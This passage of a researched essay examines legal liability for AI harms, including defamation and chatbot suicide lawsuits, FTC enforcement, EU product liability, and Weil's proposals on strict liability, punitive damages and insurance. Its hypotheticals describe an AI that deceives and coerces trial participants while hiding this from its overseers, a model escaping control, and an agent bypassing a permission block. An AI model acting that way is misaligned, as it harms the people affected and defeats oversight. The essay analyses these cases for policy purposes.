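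One customer cancelled a contract worth 150,000 dollars even after the chief executive said the story was false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at 24.7 million dollars and later estimated its total damages at 110 to 210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because the losses are tangible and the company doesn't seem to be a public figure. A private claimant can usually win by proving negligence, while a public figure must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

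So far the parties have argued about which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court after 87 days, missing the 30-day deadline, so a federal judge sent it back to the Minnesota state courts in January 2026.

Even a public figure may be able to prove fault if the company already knew about the problem. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 outputs containing false accusations that he committed sexual assault and other crimes. The Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Starbuck had been complaining publicly since 2023, and Google's legal department had received two letters from him before any of the 22 outputs appeared. In Walters's case, by contrast, no evidence showed that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

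Google relied on its disclaimers, but Judge Meghan Adams declined to consider them until there was evidence of which users had seen them. She added that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

The ruling is only a limited defeat for Google, because the judge only had to decide whether Starbuck could possibly win, and Google accepted for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Some of Starbuck's evidence is also peculiar, since his figure of 2,843,917 users who received falsehoods about him comes from the Google chatbot he accuses of making things up. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) adds that he dropped a similar case against Meta.

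In May 2026 a Munich court went further and held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked companies to a fraud scheme, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* (2026). The judges treated the overview as Google's own answer because it combined material from several websites into something none of them had published. Connor, reporting for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says they also rejected the argument that users could check the links. Google must stop spreading the claims, and each violation could cost it up to 250,000 euros. Google said it would appeal.

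A warning also mattered in the Munich case. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search made after the companies had formally complained still produced a similar answer. If other courts give complaints the same weight, developers will in effect have a duty to correct errors they know about. A newspaper can delete an article, but a model may generate the same falsehood again in different words, which makes its errors harder to correct. By late 2024 OpenAI had dealt with a few complaints by stopping ChatGPT from printing certain names. This is effective, but it also stops ChatGPT from naming other people who share those names.

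### Medical advice and harmful conversations

Courts have decided much less about physical injuries from wrong answers. The real case closest to the single overdose may be a Florida pastor's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

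American courts have traditionally protected publishers from claims over wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to pick and eat wild mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

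A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. It covers as many subjects as an encyclopedia, but it also tells one man what dose of a medicine to take, much as a chart tells a pilot the height of a hill. The chart seems the better comparison for the overdose, because the man was using the answer as an instruction. A developer would reply that the mushroom hunters were also using the encyclopedia that way, and that it would have to stop answering medical questions if it were liable for every mistake. Requiring the family to prove carelessness would address some of that worry, since they would have to show, for example, that ordinary testing would have caught the error.

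Most of the lawsuits over deaths concern *harmful conversation* rather than factual error: a chatbot allegedly encourages a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She also sued Google, alleging that it helped develop the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and kept Google in the case, as Briefly's *Did Google lie about building a deadly chatbot?* recounts. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court will review that distinction in her case.

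Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, says he had begun using ChatGPT as a study aid. His parents allege that ChatGPT later encouraged and instructed him in self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their further allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This allegation helps a product case because it suggests that a safer design was available. OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

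In February 2026 a California judge coordinated the Raines' case with eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge took over (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation could last for years. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits in October.

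Two cases concern a ChatGPT user, Stein-Erik Soelberg, and an outsider, his mother. Soelberg killed her and then himself after long use of ChatGPT. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case for the state one (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). His mother, like the strangers in the pathogen release, was not bound by any terms of use.

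These suits could do a lot for safety, but they offer limited help to someone who received a wrong answer. A jury can understand that an app should stop a conversation about suicide. But a wrong dose looks just like a right one, and the safeguard against it is greater accuracy, which developers have no obvious way to turn on.

### Free speech and Section 230

Two American legal defences that protect websites have so far protected AI developers less. *Section 230* of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook.

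Section 230 doesn't protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. This is a difficulty for a developer because its own model writes the answer. A developer would have its best argument when a model accurately repeats a falsehood from somebody's website. That argument wouldn't help with the accusations against Walters or Wolf River, which apparently appeared in no source. Google's motion against Starbuck made three arguments, about damages, publication and actual malice, and none relied on Section 230.

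Claims about design avoid the defence in another way. In March 2026 a Minnesota court held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the state's claims against TikTok, including an allegation that it exploits young users' vulnerabilities (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026). The families suing OpenAI also challenge how a service works, though the TikTok case isn't about a chatbot.

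The First Amendment matters more in defamation cases, where it is the source of the actual malice requirement. Its use as a general defense for chatbots remains untested. The judge in Garcia's case wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

OpenAI now faces a similar argument over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, which is a claim about misuse rather than a wrong answer. OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 the widow argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

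### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

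The words "likely to cause" allow the FTC to act before anyone gets hurt. Under the agency's policy since 1980, an injury can also be substantial if it does a small harm to many people or creates a significant risk of concrete harm. Ten thousand lost refunds could therefore qualify, and in principle so could a serious danger that hasn't yet caused harm.

The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated claims. DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer and, according to the FTC, had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay 193,000 dollars and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent tests found it was 53% accurate. The company agreed to stop making such claims without evidence.

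State attorneys general have similar powers. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised fewer than one severe error in 100,000 summaries, and the state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about the software's accuracy.

Proving a figure like that takes a lot of testing. If a tester checks *n* summaries and finds no severe errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To support a claim of one in 100,000, the company would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. Requiring companies to have evidence for their claims therefore leads them either to test extensively or to advertise more modestly.

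The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is now also applying consumer law to developers' safety practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported Anthropic's warning that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

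The FTC can thus ask about events that state laws on catastrophic risk leave out, and in these cases consumer law doesn't separate the two kinds of harm. A developer might not have to tell California about a model's escape if nobody was injured, but the escape could still matter to the FTC if the company had assured customers that its model was under control.

The FTC's power to act against deception is poorly suited to this purpose, however. A strict policy on deception may reward companies that promise little about safety, because they have fewer promises to break. The agency also can't easily make a company pay for a first offence, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that one of its main powers didn't allow it to recover consumers' money. Substantial fines usually come only after a company violates an earlier order or a specific rule. Political priorities also influence the FTC's work,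 and an investigation isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

### Europe treats software as a product

The EU's new *Product Liability Directive* (2024) classes software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles part of the question that American courts are still arguing about. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

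The directive also helps victims with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, which the company can then try to disprove. The company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. This defence should be weak when a model gives a wrong dose, because the developer could have found the error by questioning its own model.

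Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, and the directive's preamble states that a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. An on-screen warning about possible mistakes would therefore protect OpenAI much less in a European injury case than it did in Georgia.

But the preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a reader was injured after a newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a wrong dose from its chatbot is also just bad advice. The better reply is that software has malfunctioned if it generates a lethal dose, while the newspaper functioned normally despite the bad advice, but no court has yet settled this.

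The directive also covers only certain types of damage, namely death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It excludes purely financial loss, damaged reputations and data used for professional purposes. The family of the man who took the overdose might therefore benefit, but the sofa buyer and the company with the deleted records would not.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to help with fault-based claims. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. Europeans whose losses fall outside the new directive must still rely on each country's ordinary law.

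### What companies have to do in practice

These claims give companies reason to warn users clearly, keep evidence for the accuracy they advertise, correct errors after complaints, and add safeguards that a jury would expect.

Courts can also order precautions. In April 2026 a California judge temporarily required OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended, because his former girlfriend feared he would use ChatGPT to plan further threats (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). But the order protected one woman from one user, and it depended on her knowing about the danger.

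Lawsuits can lead companies to change a product's design before any court rules on it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls a month later. In November 2025, Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Legislators and the FTC were also pressing both companies, so it's hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to these changes.

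Some of these safeguards are now required by law. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are talking to a machine. California also requires operators to repeat that reminder at least every three hours to users they know are children, and to take measures to protect those users from sexual content.

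Both laws impose duties in advance to prevent harm to individuals, and neither sets a minimum number of deaths. In California, injured users can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, which makes some small claims worth bringing. But the laws deal with emotional dependence and self-harm, not accuracy. California's law also excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it would not help the sofa buyer.

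### Small losses and uncertain causes

Moffatt spent 15 months recovering less than 700 dollars in damages from a company that had admitted its chatbot's words were misleading. A class action can combine thousands of claims this small, but many American consumer contracts require private arbitration and forbid customers from bringing their claims together. Often only a consumer agency can realistically bring a claim over losses this small, and it can take up only a few cases.

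Large financial losses can also go uncompensated. In many American states, the *economic loss rule* prevents a customer from using negligence law to recover purely financial losses from a company with which it has a contract. The contract may also cap damages at a year's fees. If the company with the deleted data paid its supplier a million dollars a year, it could recover only 0.05% of its two-billion-dollar loss under such a cap. This isn't necessarily unjust, because businesses can negotiate or buy insurance, but the cap gives the supplier little reason to prevent the accident.

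Causation is the most serious obstacle to a lawsuit when people die. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 10,000 heart patients follow a model's wrong advice. Their illness would have killed 200 of them anyway, and the advice kills another 100. If nothing distinguishes the two groups, the chance that the advice killed any particular patient who died is one in three, so every family could lose even though the advice killed 100 people. If the advice had killed 300, the chance would be 60% and all 500 families could win, including the 200 whose relatives would have died anyway.

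Evidence from the individual case can allow a claim to succeed when it would otherwise fail. A dose ten times too high would probably show up in a blood test, so the family in the single overdose might win if a doctor ordered one. They would also need a record of the conversation, which may be in an account they can't open. A blood test can't show that advice led someone to skip a scan or wait another week.

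## The case for liability that covers both kinds of harm

A third view is that developers should pay for whatever harm their models cause, whether it comes to 800 dollars or 800 billion. This kind of liability needs no severity threshold, because the damages grow with the harm. No legislature has gone that far. The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest, since people who sue under it don't have to prove carelessness. Under the directive it replaces, people couldn't claim for property damage below 500 euros, and member states could cap a producer's liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect, at 70 million euros or more. The new directive drops both limits. But it only compensates people for harm that has already happened, so it does little about a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to make developers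 pay for that risk too.

### A price on harm

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from the fact that developers profit from their models while other people bear much of the danger. Economists call this an *externality*, and the usual remedy is to make whoever creates it pay. A tax works for carbon dioxide because every ton does about the same damage and nobody can trace a flood to one power station. Weil thinks AI differs in both respects. Two models of the same size may differ enormously in how dangerous they are, and a victim can often trace an injury to a particular system (though the heart patients' families might not be able to).

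The main advantage of liability is that it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its model best. A developer that expects to pay for accidents can invent new precautions or wait six months before releasing the model. Liability also avoids the arbitrary jump between 50 casualties and 51, because the 51st only adds one more person's damages to what the developer owes.

This view gained powerful supporters in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* recounts that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies to "stop pretending" that they needed an approval process to supersede product liability. In a later interview, reported in Chinese in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026), Sacks agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC,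 that big AI companies are responsible for their products. He also rejected exempting any company from liability in return for making its products safe. He would accept some standards for transparency and audits, so he doesn't rely on lawsuits alone.

### Strict liability

Sacks and Weil mean different things by liability. *Strict liability* applies even if the defendant was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners must pay for any injuries, whatever precautions they took. Under ordinary negligence law, if a man runs somebody over in a large car, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. A developer that runs all the standard tests will therefore probably escape liability for negligence if a user gets around the safeguards and commits an enormous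 scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

The product liability that Sacks recommends has much the same weakness in the United States. Someone injured by a badly designed product usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Nobody knows how to build a fully reliable model, so the victim may have no better design to point to (Weil, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, AXRP podcast, 2024). Weil still argued in October 2026 that American law needs to change before AI companies will be held responsible for catastrophic risks (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*). Desai's *‘Strict liability’* similarly argues that strict liability would move the risk from the public to the companies seeking the profits.

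Courts already apply strict liability to *abnormally dangerous activities*, meaning uncommon activities that carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a frontier model is uncommon. Weil thinks judges could extend the doctrine to it but probably won't, so he prefers a statute. Covering both kinds of harm would require a statute anyway, because the doctrine concerns physical harm and the sofa buyer could not use it to recover the 800 dollars.

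Strict liability for wrong answers can lead a developer to withdraw a service that saves more people than it kills. Suppose a model's medical advice saves 300 people a year and kills 100, and courts award ten million dollars for each death. The developer would owe a billion dollars a year. If it earned only 400 million from medical questions, it would stop answering them, and a net 200 more people would die each year. Weil replies that governments should reward such benefits with subsidies, not by excusing companies from liability for the harm they cause. A subsidy of a little over 600 million dollars a year would keep this developer answering medical questions, if a legislature were willing to pay it. This problem hardly arises with the pathogen, because a developer gives up very little by refusing to help strangers release one.

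### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Even under strict liability, victims cannot collect money that a company doesn't have. Weil understands that insurance policies tend to cover at most about 10 billion dollars, so a developer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost 100 billion or 10 trillion. He would make developers pay for disasters that could have happened but didn't. He would do this through *punitive damages*, which courts normally add to a victim's compensation to punish malice or recklessness.

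Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred of the participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would divide the $2 billion among the victims, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

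The same reasoning works for much longer odds. Suppose a flaw in a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a 10-trillion-dollar loss, for an expected cost of 10 million dollars. Suppose it also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to an ordinary lawsuit. If the court in that lawsuit adds 100 million dollars to the damages, the developer's expected extra payment is 10 million dollars, which is what it should pay for the risk of the larger loss.

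In this illustration 100,000 small cases occur for every catastrophe. The extra damages rise quickly if small cases are rarer:

| Small cases for each catastrophe | Extra damages in each case | Could a developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100 million | A large one could |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | Only a very rich or very well insured one |
| 10 | $1 trillion | No |

Weil accepts that his method is unlikely to work with only ten small cases for each catastrophe.

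The full formula appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil:

S = N × (Cp / Ct) × (Ep / Ea)

- S is the extra damages that one victim receives.
- N is the expected cost of the disasters that would be too large to compensate.
- Cp is this victim's own loss.
- Ct is the total compensable harm to be expected from what the developer did.
- Ep is the *elasticity*, which measures how far the risk of catastrophe falls when the developer reduces the risk of this victim's injury. If halving one also halves the other, the elasticity is 1.
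- Ea is the average elasticity across all the compensable injuries.

In the illustration, N is $10 million. If the victim of the small accident loses $1 million, Ct is $100,000, because the accident had only a one-in-ten chance of happening. There is only one kind of injury, so the elasticities cancel out, and S is $10 million times ten, or $100 million.

Weil suggests using the harm the system actually did as a shortcut for Ct, but the damages would then be too low. Ct would be a million dollars and the extra damages only 10 million, so the developer could expect to pay one million, a tenth of the risk it created. The drug trial has the same problem. Two billion dollars is the right total if the trial was almost sure to go wrong, but if the chance was one in ten, the victims should share 20 billion. A jury therefore has to estimate the odds of both the accident that happened and the one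 that didn't.

### Does the small failure reveal the large one?

The method works only for small accidents whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely. The drug trial probably qualifies, since a developer that stopped its system from deceiving volunteers would also make worse deceptions less likely. The single overdose probably doesn't, because training the model better on medicine would have prevented it but done nothing to stop the model from helping with a weapon. The man's family should therefore get only ordinary compensation.

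Weil included elasticity in his formula to make this distinction, but the formula doesn't quite succeed because it compares each injury's elasticity only with the average. Suppose wrong doses are the only accidents a model causes, and their elasticity is 0.01. The average is then also 0.01, so the ratio is 1 and the whole charge for the pathogen falls on the dosage cases. In the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil describes a stricter rule that would prevent this. Courts would award extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm also reduce the large risk. But if all the lawsuits are over dosage errors, the developer would pay nothing for the danger of the pathogen.

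Some accidents would meet the stricter rule. A man who gets a model's help to poison one neighbour exposes the same weak safeguard that could let someone else poison a city. The pathogen release is a good candidate, because a large developer could compensate the 200 families, and a more contagious pathogen might have killed millions. The deleted data is a less clear case, because a misread instruction reveals little about whether an agent would escape human control, although an agent that had bypassed a permission block would reveal more.

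Weil concedes that a developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, but he says he has no strong reason to expect this. There is some reason to worry about weapons, though, because the first serious attack could succeed.

### Can a jury estimate one in a million?

Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ by factors of ten or more, and jurors would have to choose among them. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk rests on some estimate, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be. A jury can study a system that has failed, while a regulator has to guess before anything has gone wrong. That is a fair point, but regulators can usually revise a mistaken rule more easily than a court can revise a final judgment.

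Weil also argues that juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average. But overestimating and underestimating a probability by the same factor don't cancel out. In the illustration, the right award is $100 million. A jury that thinks the catastrophe is ten times more likely than it is will award $1 billion, and one that thinks it is ten times less likely will award $10 million. If these two awards and the right one are equally common, the average is $370 million, nearly four times the right award.

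He proposes that experts reduce the guesswork by testing the failed model. For each way the model might have caused a catastrophe, they would estimate whether it was able to do so and how likely it was to do so. The jury would then have to decide what a reasonable developer should have believed before the release and ignore what happened afterwards, which is hard with the victims in the courtroom.

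American law also presents obstacles. Most states require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and a legislature could change that rule but not the constitutional limits on these awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in Weil's drug trial is 200 times the compensation. A 1993 decision helps him, because the Court upheld 10 million dollars in punitive damages on a loss of 19,000 dollars, and the justices who joined the lead opinion considered the harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. Weil hopes that a statute giving developers clear notice would satisfy the Court.

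In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that the threat of such awards would make developers more careful, even if it were lawful. The awards would be so unpredictable that a company might consider lawyers a safer investment than safeguards. He proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each training run, based on a regular survey of experts, in return for cover against the largest losses. Developers would at least know the price before they trained the model. Experts would disagree in the survey just as they would before a jury, but the survey would produce one estimate for everybody, and the government could correct it the following year.

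### When somebody else commits the crime

In the pathogen release, a man chose to kill people, and a developer will argue that his choice broke the chain of causation between its model and the deaths. American courts have often accepted such arguments. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against companies that made the fertiliser used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The court did not think the makers should have foreseen that terrorists would turn a harmless product into a weapon.

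The argument is weaker when the crime is what the defendant should have guarded against. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against the airlines and Boeing, because people in aviation could foresee that hijackers might crash a plane. An AI developer looks more like an airline than a fertiliser company. It builds safeguards against people who want biological weapons, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of that danger, so it would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen such an attack.

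Even under strict liability, victims must prove that the model made a difference, and the developer may argue that the killer would have succeeded without it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil wants courts to take a broad view of what a developer could foresee. That would address the objection that the killer chose to do the harm, but victims would still have to prove that the model made a difference.

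Since 2005, federal law has protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, and AI developers might ask for the same protection. Weil answers that nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, while developers can build models that help students and refuse to help poisoners. His answer holds for help with pathogens, where the requests a model should refuse are fairly distinctive. It is less convincing for cybersecurity, because a defender looking for weaknesses in a network asks many of the same questions as an attacker.

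Another reason for caution in such cases is that companies have less incentive to defend themselves against cyberattacks if a developer compensates them, and attackers then make more money. The economist Joshua Gans therefore finds that the right amount of liability can be less than the full loss, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). This matters much less for the pathogen's victims, who could have done almost nothing to protect themselves.

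### Compulsory insurance

Weil answers several of these objections by proposing to require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. An executive who thinks the danger is nonsense won't fear a lawsuit, but he would still have to persuade an insurer to sell him a policy. He would also start paying when the model is released, not after an accident or years of appeals. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that the developers who get ahead may be the ones who most underestimate the risks, and insurance would make them pay for the risks they underestimate.

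Insurers would have to be willing to sell the cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sets out the conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses happen by chance and that the largest possible loss has a limit. A deliberate attack with a pathogen meets neither condition very well. If no company will insure a model, Weil thinks the developer should either find enough capital to cover the risk or not release the model. That position is consistent, but it gives cautious insurers a veto over technology they may not understand.

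The insurance is also hard to combine with Weil's damages. California, New York and some other states don't let companies insure against punitive damages, because the punishment is meant to fall on the company itself. An insurer there would charge a developer for the ordinary compensation and ignore the 100 million dollars added for the catastrophe, so the premium would leave out the risk that Weil wants to price. A legislature would have to make an exception or call the extra damages something else.

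### The nuclear precedent

The United States has had compulsory insurance for a possible catastrophe since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to help start a nuclear power industry. The Act makes the owners of reactors responsible for the public's losses, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the money is arranged:

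1. The owner of each site buys 500 million dollars of private insurance.
2. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to 158 million dollars per reactor, about 15 billion in total.
3. A surcharge of 5% can bring the total to about 16.3 billion. Above that the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay the rest.

The scheme has never faced a serious test. The largest payments, about 71 million dollars, followed the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The 2011 Fukushima disaster did more than 90 billion dollars of damage to the public, and a similar accident at three American reactors would exceed the industry's limit by over 40 billion. The second layer would also pay slowly. No owner has to contribute more than 24.7 million dollars per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

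Critics call the cap a subsidy. Weil objects that it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters, since the owners stop paying where the danger is greatest. He adds that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Trout replies that bankruptcy limits every company's liability anyway. If a developer has 10 billion dollars, a cap of 200 billion with compulsory insurance makes it pay for up to twenty times as much harm. He doubts that a much higher cap would make developers any more careful. His reply is good if somebody will sell the insurance, but 200 billion dollars is twenty times the largest policy that Weil thinks insurers offer.

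The second layer may be the most useful part for AI. Every owner pays for a meltdown at a competitor's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. According to Trout, when a utility once ignored warnings from the industry's own inspection body, the body took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the company's top executives lost their jobs. An article in Lawfare proposes something similar for AI, with frontier developers jointly covering damages that one of them cannot pay. But far fewer companies would share the bill. Five developers splitting $15 billion would owe $3 billion each, and a careful one might resent paying for a reckless rival.

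Only a government could pay for losses above these layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the government could demand security measures and fees in return, and notes that the nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that public money could leave companies with the profits and taxpayers with the losses. Both could be right, because a government that collects fees every year appears to profit until it has to pay for the first disaster.

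A scheme like this would also need a severity threshold, because developers, insurers and the government must know which accidents count before they can agree who pays for them. Liability works without a threshold only while the developer can pay. Trout suggests defining the accidents that count partly by the amount of money lost and partly by the kind of failure or weapon involved.

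## Whether many small harms should count as one catastrophe

A severity threshold cannot be applied until somebody decides which deaths or losses to add together. The laws in California, New York and Illinois count only the casualties of a single incident. A fault that kills one person at a time therefore cannot reach the threshold, however many people it kills, unless a court treats the release of the faulty model as the incident.

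Suppose that people have a billion conversations a week with a model, and that one in every 50 million contains a fatal error. That comes to 20 deaths a week and about 1,040 a year, roughly twenty times the Californian threshold, although no single incident kills more than one person. At the Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per death, the loss is about $14 billion a year.

Testing before release would probably miss an error this rare. To show that the rate of fatal errors was below one in 50 million, a tester would have to check about 150 million conversations and find none. The arithmetic is the same as for Pieces Technologies' hospital software.

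*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act over whether many small harms should count as one catastrophe. The paper proposes criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases. In one, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, at a rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image would not have met the paper's standard for severe harm, but the case as a whole met the criteria because one of them groups incidents with the same root cause.

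Another way to count is by time. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has drafted a state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the harm could be 100 deaths in one event or over any 12 months. The two rules give different results:

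| Harm | Deaths in the worst incident | Deaths in a year | More than 50 in one incident? | At least 100 in a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fatal error per 50 million conversations | 1 | 1,040 | No | Yes |
| Sixty overdoses | 1 | 60 | No | No |
| Pathogen release | 200 | 200 | Yes | Yes |

Counting many small harms as one catastrophe would not by itself bring wrong answers under SB 53. An answer that gives a wrong dose would still involve none of the law's three pathways, so legislators would also have to add a fourth.

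### Do the errors have a common cause?

A model's errors could cause 1,040 deaths through one wrong fact about a common medicine or through a thousand unrelated mistakes. Only the wrong fact is much like a defective product. The unrelated mistakes have one cause only in the loose sense that everyone who uses the same version of a model gets answers from the same weights.

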